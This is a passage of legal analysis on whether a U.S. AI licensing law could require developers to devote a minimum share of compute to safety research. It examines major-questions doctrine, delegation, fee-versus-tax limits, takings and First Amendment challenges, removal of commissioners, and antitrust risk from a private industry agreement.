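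The cost of the floor is another obstacle, because in what it calls "major questions" cases, the Supreme Court has refused to read vague wording as a grant of vast economic or political power. Chief Justice Roberts reviewed those cases in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), where the Court held that an emergency powers law did not allow the President to impose tariffs.

| Case | Words in the statute | Power the Court did not find |
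|---|---|---|
| *NFIB v. OSHA* (2022) | "safe and healthful working conditions" | a vaccine mandate covering 84 million people |
| *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) | "best system of emission reduction" | forcing a nationwide move away from coal |
| *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023) | "waive or modify" | canceling $430 billion of student debt |
| *Learning Resources* (2026) | "regulate … importation" | tariffs of any size and length |

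The workplace safety case is the most worrying for an AI agency because OSHA, like such an agency, had a broad safety mandate. In the West Virginia case, Roberts counted billions of dollars in compliance costs among the stakes. If five developers of Anthropic's size each raised their safety share from 6% to 20%, the cost would be around $17 billion a year. Roberts also treated a lack of historical precedent as a warning sign, and no federal agency is known to have set a research quota for license holders on its own authority.

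Only two other justices joined that part of Roberts's opinion, and the law firm Dorsey describes it as non-precedential. But the earlier cases still bind lower courts.

The agency's best reply would be to cite another vaccine case. On the same day that it blocked OSHA's mandate, the Supreme Court allowed one for staff at hospitals and other facilities that take Medicare or Medicaid money. A statute let the health secretary set conditions for those facilities in the interest of patients' health and safety, and the secretary had long done so. An AI agency could say that it, too, was setting safety conditions for companies it already supervised, but a new agency would have no such history to cite.

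Courts would also defer less to an agency than they would have a few years ago. Until 2024, judges generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* ended that practice, so judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. If Congress has expressly left a choice to an agency, judges check that the agency stayed within its limits and gave sensible reasons.

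A court could therefore strike down the 20% rule under a "public interest" mandate but uphold the same rule under a statute that explicitly required the agency to set a minimum safety research share. Congress should also specify who defines safety research. Otherwise a judge might have to decide whether training a model to report its own mistakes counts as safety research.

### Leaving the percentage to the agency

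If the statute didn't set the compute threshold, opponents would argue that Congress had given its lawmaking power to an agency. The Constitution lets Congress leave choices to an agency if Congress supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide them. The Supreme Court has found that principle missing only twice, both times in 1935.

The Supreme Court considered a similar open-ended percentage in *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Telecommunications companies must pay into a fund that subsidizes service for poor and rural customers, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Every quarter the FCC sets the rate by dividing the fund's expected costs by the companies' expected revenue. For the first quarter of 2022 the rate was 25.2%, so a company that expected $100 million in revenue owed $25.2 million.

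The challengers argued that a law that raises money must contain a fixed rate or a cap. The Supreme Court rejected that argument 6–3. Congress had required contributions to be "sufficient" for the program, which the majority read as both a minimum and a maximum. Congress had also specified who should benefit and what kinds of service the fund could support. Americans for Prosperity Foundation, an advocacy group, had backed the challengers, and its *Loper Surfaces in FCC v. Consumers’ Research* treats the ruling as a missed chance to revive the limits on delegation.

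Guidance for the agency could matter more than a numeric limit. Justice Kagan's majority opinion gave the example of a law letting the FCC collect any amount up to $5 trillion, which would have a cap but no real limit. An AI statute that only allowed "any share from 5% to 33%" would have a similar weakness. It should also state the goal, such as finding and fixing serious risks that existing methods can't control, and list the evidence the agency must consider. A range would still be useful because the three dissenters wanted a rate or cap for taxes, and their view might one day win a majority.

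The agency also could not let the industry set the research share. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set binding rules for the others. The Court later allowed a private company to calculate the FCC's projections because the FCC appoints the company's board and can revise its figures. A body of AI developers modeled on the nuclear industry's INPO could therefore recommend a research share, but the agency would have to make the decision.

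### Fee or tax

Requiring a company to do a minimum amount of its own research would raise no money for the government, but a levy for outside research would. Under the model condition, a company that fell short of its required hours would also pay into a fund. If an agency imposed either charge without clear authority from Congress, a court would ask whether it was a fee or a tax.

The leading case is the Supreme Court's *National Cable Television Assn., Inc. v. United States* (1974). The FCC had estimated that regulating cable television would cost it $1,145,400, and it charged cable systems 30 cents a year per subscriber to recover the money. The fee was only about 0.5% of a typical system's subscription revenue, but the Court told the FCC to reconsider it. The Court reasoned that a fee pays for a benefit that the rest of society doesn't share, such as permission to run a station. Some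 of the FCC's work protected the public, and charging the companies for that work would be closer to a tax, which only Congress can levy.

In a companion case, *FPC v. New England Power*, the Supreme Court ruled that the Federal Power Commission could not use its fee power to charge a whole industry for general regulation. The Court explained that a fee presupposes that a company has applied for a service or received a specific benefit.

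A research levy would fail this test. Larkfield could owe about $1.05 billion a year under a 20% levy, far more than an agency would spend processing its license. Supporters also defend the levy by arguing that the research helps the public and rival companies, but those wider benefits make the levy look like a tax.

*Learning Resources* rules out another option, because six justices agreed that a power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to tax them. The government could not name any statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. Calling the charge a "license fee" might not make it lawful. The Supreme Court allowed license fees on imported oil in 1976, but Roberts pointed out that the trade law that authorized them expressly mentions duties.

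If Congress wrote the levy into law, it would matter much less whether the levy was called a fee or a tax. The majority in *Consumers' Research* called the line between the two "a morass" and applied the same delegation test to both. Careful sponsors would still introduce the bill in the House, where the Constitution requires revenue bills to start. They would also have to create the research fund by statute, because federal law otherwise sends money that an agency collects to the Treasury. Even a charge that Congress expressly authorizes needs a working program behind it. A court ordered the Energy Department to propose a nuclear waste fee of zero because the department had no such program.

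### Connection and proportion

The Constitution limits what Congress can demand in exchange for a license. The government may not use a permit as leverage to make someone give up a constitutional right, even if it could lawfully refuse the permit. Courts have developed this rule furthest for building permits, where the right at stake is compensation for property the government takes.

In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), a family wanted to replace a small beach house with a bigger one. The Commission was worried about the view of the sea from the road, but it demanded that the family let the public walk along its beach. The Supreme Court found no real connection between the view and the demand. In *Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994), an Oregon city required a store owner who wanted to expand to give up land for a bicycle path. The Court accepted that the path was connected to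 the extra traffic a bigger store would bring, but held that the city had not shown the demand was roughly proportional to that traffic.

*Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013) extended both tests to demands for money. *Sheetz v. County of El Dorado* (2024) held that they also apply to conditions written by legislatures, not just those that officials choose case by case. The county had required George Sheetz to pay a $23,420 traffic fee to put a manufactured home on his land, under a fee schedule it had adopted for everyone.

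*Sheetz* did not settle how closely such a schedule must fit each applicant. Venable's *SCOTUS Rules for Landowner in Fifth Amendment Takings Clause Case* (2024) reports that three justices stressed that the decision does not forbid reasonable formulas for whole classes of development, while Justice Gorsuch wrote that the test is the same for a class as for a single property. In July 2025, a California court then applied the tests and upheld the county's fee, according to the law firm Manatt's *Even Under the Nollan/Dolan Test, the Court of Appeal Holds Development Fees*. Four months later, an Oregon property owner won a related case in the Ninth Circuit. The owner's lawyers at the Pacific Legal Foundation say the ruling means government cannot use permits to make private businesses subsidize public infrastructure.

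A 20% research floor would probably pass the connection test, since training frontier models creates the risks that safety researchers study. The proportionality test would be harder to pass. The floor rises with a company's research, but the agency would also need evidence that the right share is 20% and not 10%, and nobody has that evidence yet. *Dolan* requires some effort to measure the right share, though not a precise calculation.

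A license would be more likely to survive a legal challenge if it gave developers a choice. According to the official summary of *Koontz*, reproduced in RegAlert (2026), the landowner would have had no case if at least one of the options the district offered had passed the tests. A license could let Larkfield either meet the 20% floor or research weaknesses that evaluators had found in its own models. The second option would be easier to defend as proportional.

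The government, however, would first argue that these tests don't apply. The Supreme Court developed them for land, where an owner who needs a permit is easy to pressure and the demand concerns a particular piece of property. In a 1998 case about coal companies' duty to pay for retired miners' health care, five justices thought that a general duty to pay money was not a taking. A rule about how a company uses its own chips is even less like taking land than a duty to pay money is.

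Developers could respond by citing *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), which concerned union organizers' access to farms. In that case, Chief Justice Roberts discussed licenses and registrations in general, in terms of connection and proportion. But he also wrote that reasonable health and safety inspections should easily pass that test, so the case helps an agency that wants to put auditors inside a laboratory.

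### Pesticides and raisins

Two cases about permission to sell a product resemble AI licensing more closely than the building permit cases do. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), Monsanto had to give the government its safety data to register a pesticide. The Environmental Protection Agency could then disclose some of the data and use it to assess competitors' products. The Supreme Court agreed that trade secrets are property. But it found no taking of data that Monsanto submitted after Congress set these terms in 1978, because the company knew the terms and chose to register anyway. Monsanto could claim compensation for some earlier data that it had submitted under a legal guarantee of confidentiality.

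The Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). To support prices, a federal program made raisin growers hand over part of their crop, 47% one year and 30% the next. The government argued that growers accepted this when they chose to sell raisins. The Court ruled that the government had taken the raisins and owed compensation. It said *Monsanto* did not apply because selling raisins is not a special benefit from the government, and it noted that raisins, unlike pesticides, are not dangerous.

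A developer would argue that it is more like the raisin grower, because it trained models lawfully for years before anyone demanded a license. The government would argue that a model able to help someone build a biological weapon is closer to a pesticide. The government probably has the stronger argument, provided that Congress records the evidence of danger when it passes the law.

The form of the duty matters as much as the danger. Under a floor, Larkfield keeps its accelerators and decides which safety experiments to run on them. If the license required it to hand over 60,000 accelerators to outside researchers, the duty would look much more like taking a share of the crop. A levy collected in compute should therefore also let the company pay in cash, because a cash payment is easier to defend as a tax.

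*Monsanto* also supports a duty to publish safety results, as long as it covers only research done after the license terms are known. If the duty also covered a company's older files, the government could have to pay a great deal of compensation, because those files may contain secrets the company reasonably expected to keep.

### Licenses to publish a model

Courts treat a requirement to get official approval before publishing as a prior restraint, which they almost always strike down. Requiring a license to release a model would raise this problem most directly if the developer wanted to publish the weights.

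Courts have not settled whether an AI model is speech. In the 1990s, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required him to get a license before posting encryption code. A Ninth Circuit panel ruled for him in 1999, but the court withdrew that opinion to hear the case again, and the government relaxed the rules. In 2000, the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The next year, the Second Circuit upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. It accepted that the code was speech but allowed the government to regulate what the code did.

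A model's weights are harder to defend as speech than source code is, because they are billions of numbers that nobody reads, though researchers learn from studying them. A model's answers look more like speech, but in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to hold, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, that a chatbot's output was speech.

A developer would argue that a model is a means of communicating and that officials who approve releases could favor models whose answers they like. The FCC's pressure on ABC makes this a realistic worry. The government would argue that it was regulating a dangerous capability, regardless of the opinions the model expressed. That argument is strongest if the license depends on tests for capabilities such as hacking, and weakest if an official can consider whether the model is biased. In 1965 the Supreme Court required a film licensing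 board to decide quickly and go to court promptly if it wanted to ban a film. A release license would therefore be more likely to be upheld if it included deadlines and fast court review.

### Research, publication and compelled support

Because the research floor does not stop anyone from publishing, the government could defend it as a rule about how companies use machines, like one that makes a factory spend money on ventilation. Developers would reply that the First Amendment protects scientific research as a form of inquiry, and that the floor makes them study subjects the government has chosen. The definition of safety research would therefore have to stay neutral about conclusions. For example, it could count research that measures whether models deceive users, but it should not count only research that finds they do.

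The duty to publish results is more open to a First Amendment challenge because it forces a company to speak. The Supreme Court allows the government to require plain factual statements about a product if the duty isn't too burdensome, but in 2018 it blocked a California law that made pregnancy centers post notices about abortion. Experimental methods and measurements are factual, but making Larkfield state how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe would be legally riskier because experts disagree about the answer.

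A levy could be challenged for making companies pay for someone else's speech. In *United States v. United Foods* (2001), mushroom growers won the right not to fund generic mushroom advertisements. Four years later, beef producers lost a similar case because the government controlled the beef advertisements, which made them its own speech. If officials approved every paper from an AI research fund, the levy would be easier to defend in court, but fewer people would trust the research. If independent scientists ran the fund, Larkfield could object to financing papers that describe its products as dangerous. The government could answer that it has long used taxes to fund independent science, including research that reflects badly on some taxpayers.

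Targeting a few companies is also legally risky. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on paper and ink that fell on only a few large newspapers. In *Leathers v. Medlock* (1991), it upheld Arkansas's extension of its general sales tax to cable television because the tax did not threaten to suppress particular ideas. The cable industry's state association alone represented about 80 operators. A levy on five AI developers would have as few targets as the ink tax, so the statute should define them by spending or danger and never by the content of their models' output.

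Broadcasting precedents would be little help to the government here. In *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969), the Supreme Court upheld a rule requiring stations to give people they attacked a chance to reply. It reasoned that there were too few frequencies for everyone who wanted one, so license holders had to share their frequencies to some extent. An AI developer gets no exclusive public channel, and its license wouldn't stop anyone else from training a model.

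Supporters of an AI license would have to justify it by the danger of the models rather than the scarcity of chips and electricity. That scarcity is economic, and in 1974 the Supreme Court rejected a right of reply for newspapers even though few people could afford to start a newspaper. The Court later declined to extend the scarcity argument from broadcasting to cable television or the internet.

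### Taking a license away

The Administrative Procedure Act, at 5 U.S.C. 558, protects almost every federal license holder. Before an agency starts to suspend or revoke a license, it must give the holder written notice of the violation and a chance to comply. The agency can skip these steps if the violation was willful or if public health, interest or safety requires faster action.

The second chance could weaken a research floor. Larkfield might stay at 5% until the agency sent a notice, then move enough accelerators to reach 20% and keep its license. If it fell short again the next year, the agency might have to send another notice. Congress could prevent this by requiring a company to make up the missing hours before it counts as compliant, and by treating a second serious shortfall within, say, three years as willful.

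Section 558 does not by itself guarantee a trial-like hearing, so the statute should say what kind of hearing a developer gets. The Constitution also requires a fair process before the government takes away a license that a business depends on, though in an emergency the hearing can come soon afterward. The government may have to go to court to impose the most severe payments. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a person accused of securities fraud has a right to a jury when the SEC seeks a civil penalty. Charging Larkfield triple for deliberately misreported research hours would look much like a fraud penalty.

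### A regulator the President can fire

Congress has often tried to protect regulators from political pressure by letting the President remove them only for misconduct or neglect. In March 2025, President Trump fired the Federal Trade Commission's two Democrats because their service didn't fit his administration's priorities. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that he could. The decision ended the removal protection for the commission's members and overruled a 1935 precedent that had protected such officials.

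The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the President can now probably fire members of dozens of similar commissions without cause. The Federal Reserve is an exception. The same day, the Court sided with a Fed governor whom Trump had tried to fire, in a separate ruling that *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes as narrow. The Court relied on the Fed's distinct history, which a new AI commission would not share. A commission that licensed developers, wrote rules and imposed penalties would use the kind of power that the *Slaughter* majority said the President must control.

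The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could still require a minimum number of members for a decision, or more than a bare majority. On a five-member AI commission with three members from the President's party, requiring four votes to lower the minimum for safety research would let the other two members block the change. The President could fire those two and leave their seats empty. The remaining three still could not lower the minimum, but they also could not approve any new models if licenses required four votes.

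Setting the percentage in the statute would protect it better, because a president would need Congress to change it. Officials could still decline to enforce it, and courts seldom order an agency to bring an enforcement case. The statute could make the payment for a shortfall due automatically and allow competitors to sue. A developer that had met the floor would have a motive to sue and a plausible injury, since a rival that ignored the floor would have more chips for capability research.

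### The antitrust risk of a private agreement

Developers could avoid most of these problems by agreeing among themselves to put at least 20% of their research compute into safety. But antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and this one would also limit the share each developer could put into making better products to 80%.

A lawsuit filed in California on September 18, 2026, shows the antitrust risk. Subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Their main evidence is that Amodei published an essay on September 12 urging cooperation on a slowdown, and the other companies' leaders publicly agreed that day. The plaintiffs would have to prove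 that the companies had an agreement, and public statements of support may not amount to one.

The plaintiffs don't object to safety spending itself. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own. They also say the companies may ask Congress or the White House for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Amodei had suggested a narrow government waiver for safety discussions, while Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin.

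Good intentions would be a weak defense against an antitrust claim. In the 1970s a national society of engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978, holding that antitrust law does not let competitors decide that competition itself is too dangerous. AI developers could try to distinguish their case by showing that customers would get safer and more reliable models, but doing so would take years of litigation under the threat of triple damages.

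A statutory floor avoids this because each company would be obeying the law rather than an agreement with its rivals. Companies can also lobby for such a law together, since the Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying since 1961. Informal encouragement from officials gives much less protection. In 1940 the Court held that oil companies could not defend a scheme to prop up gasoline prices on the grounds that federal officials had known about it and gone along. The White House accord is voluntary, so it would give its signatories little protection if they used their meetings to agree on a common research share.
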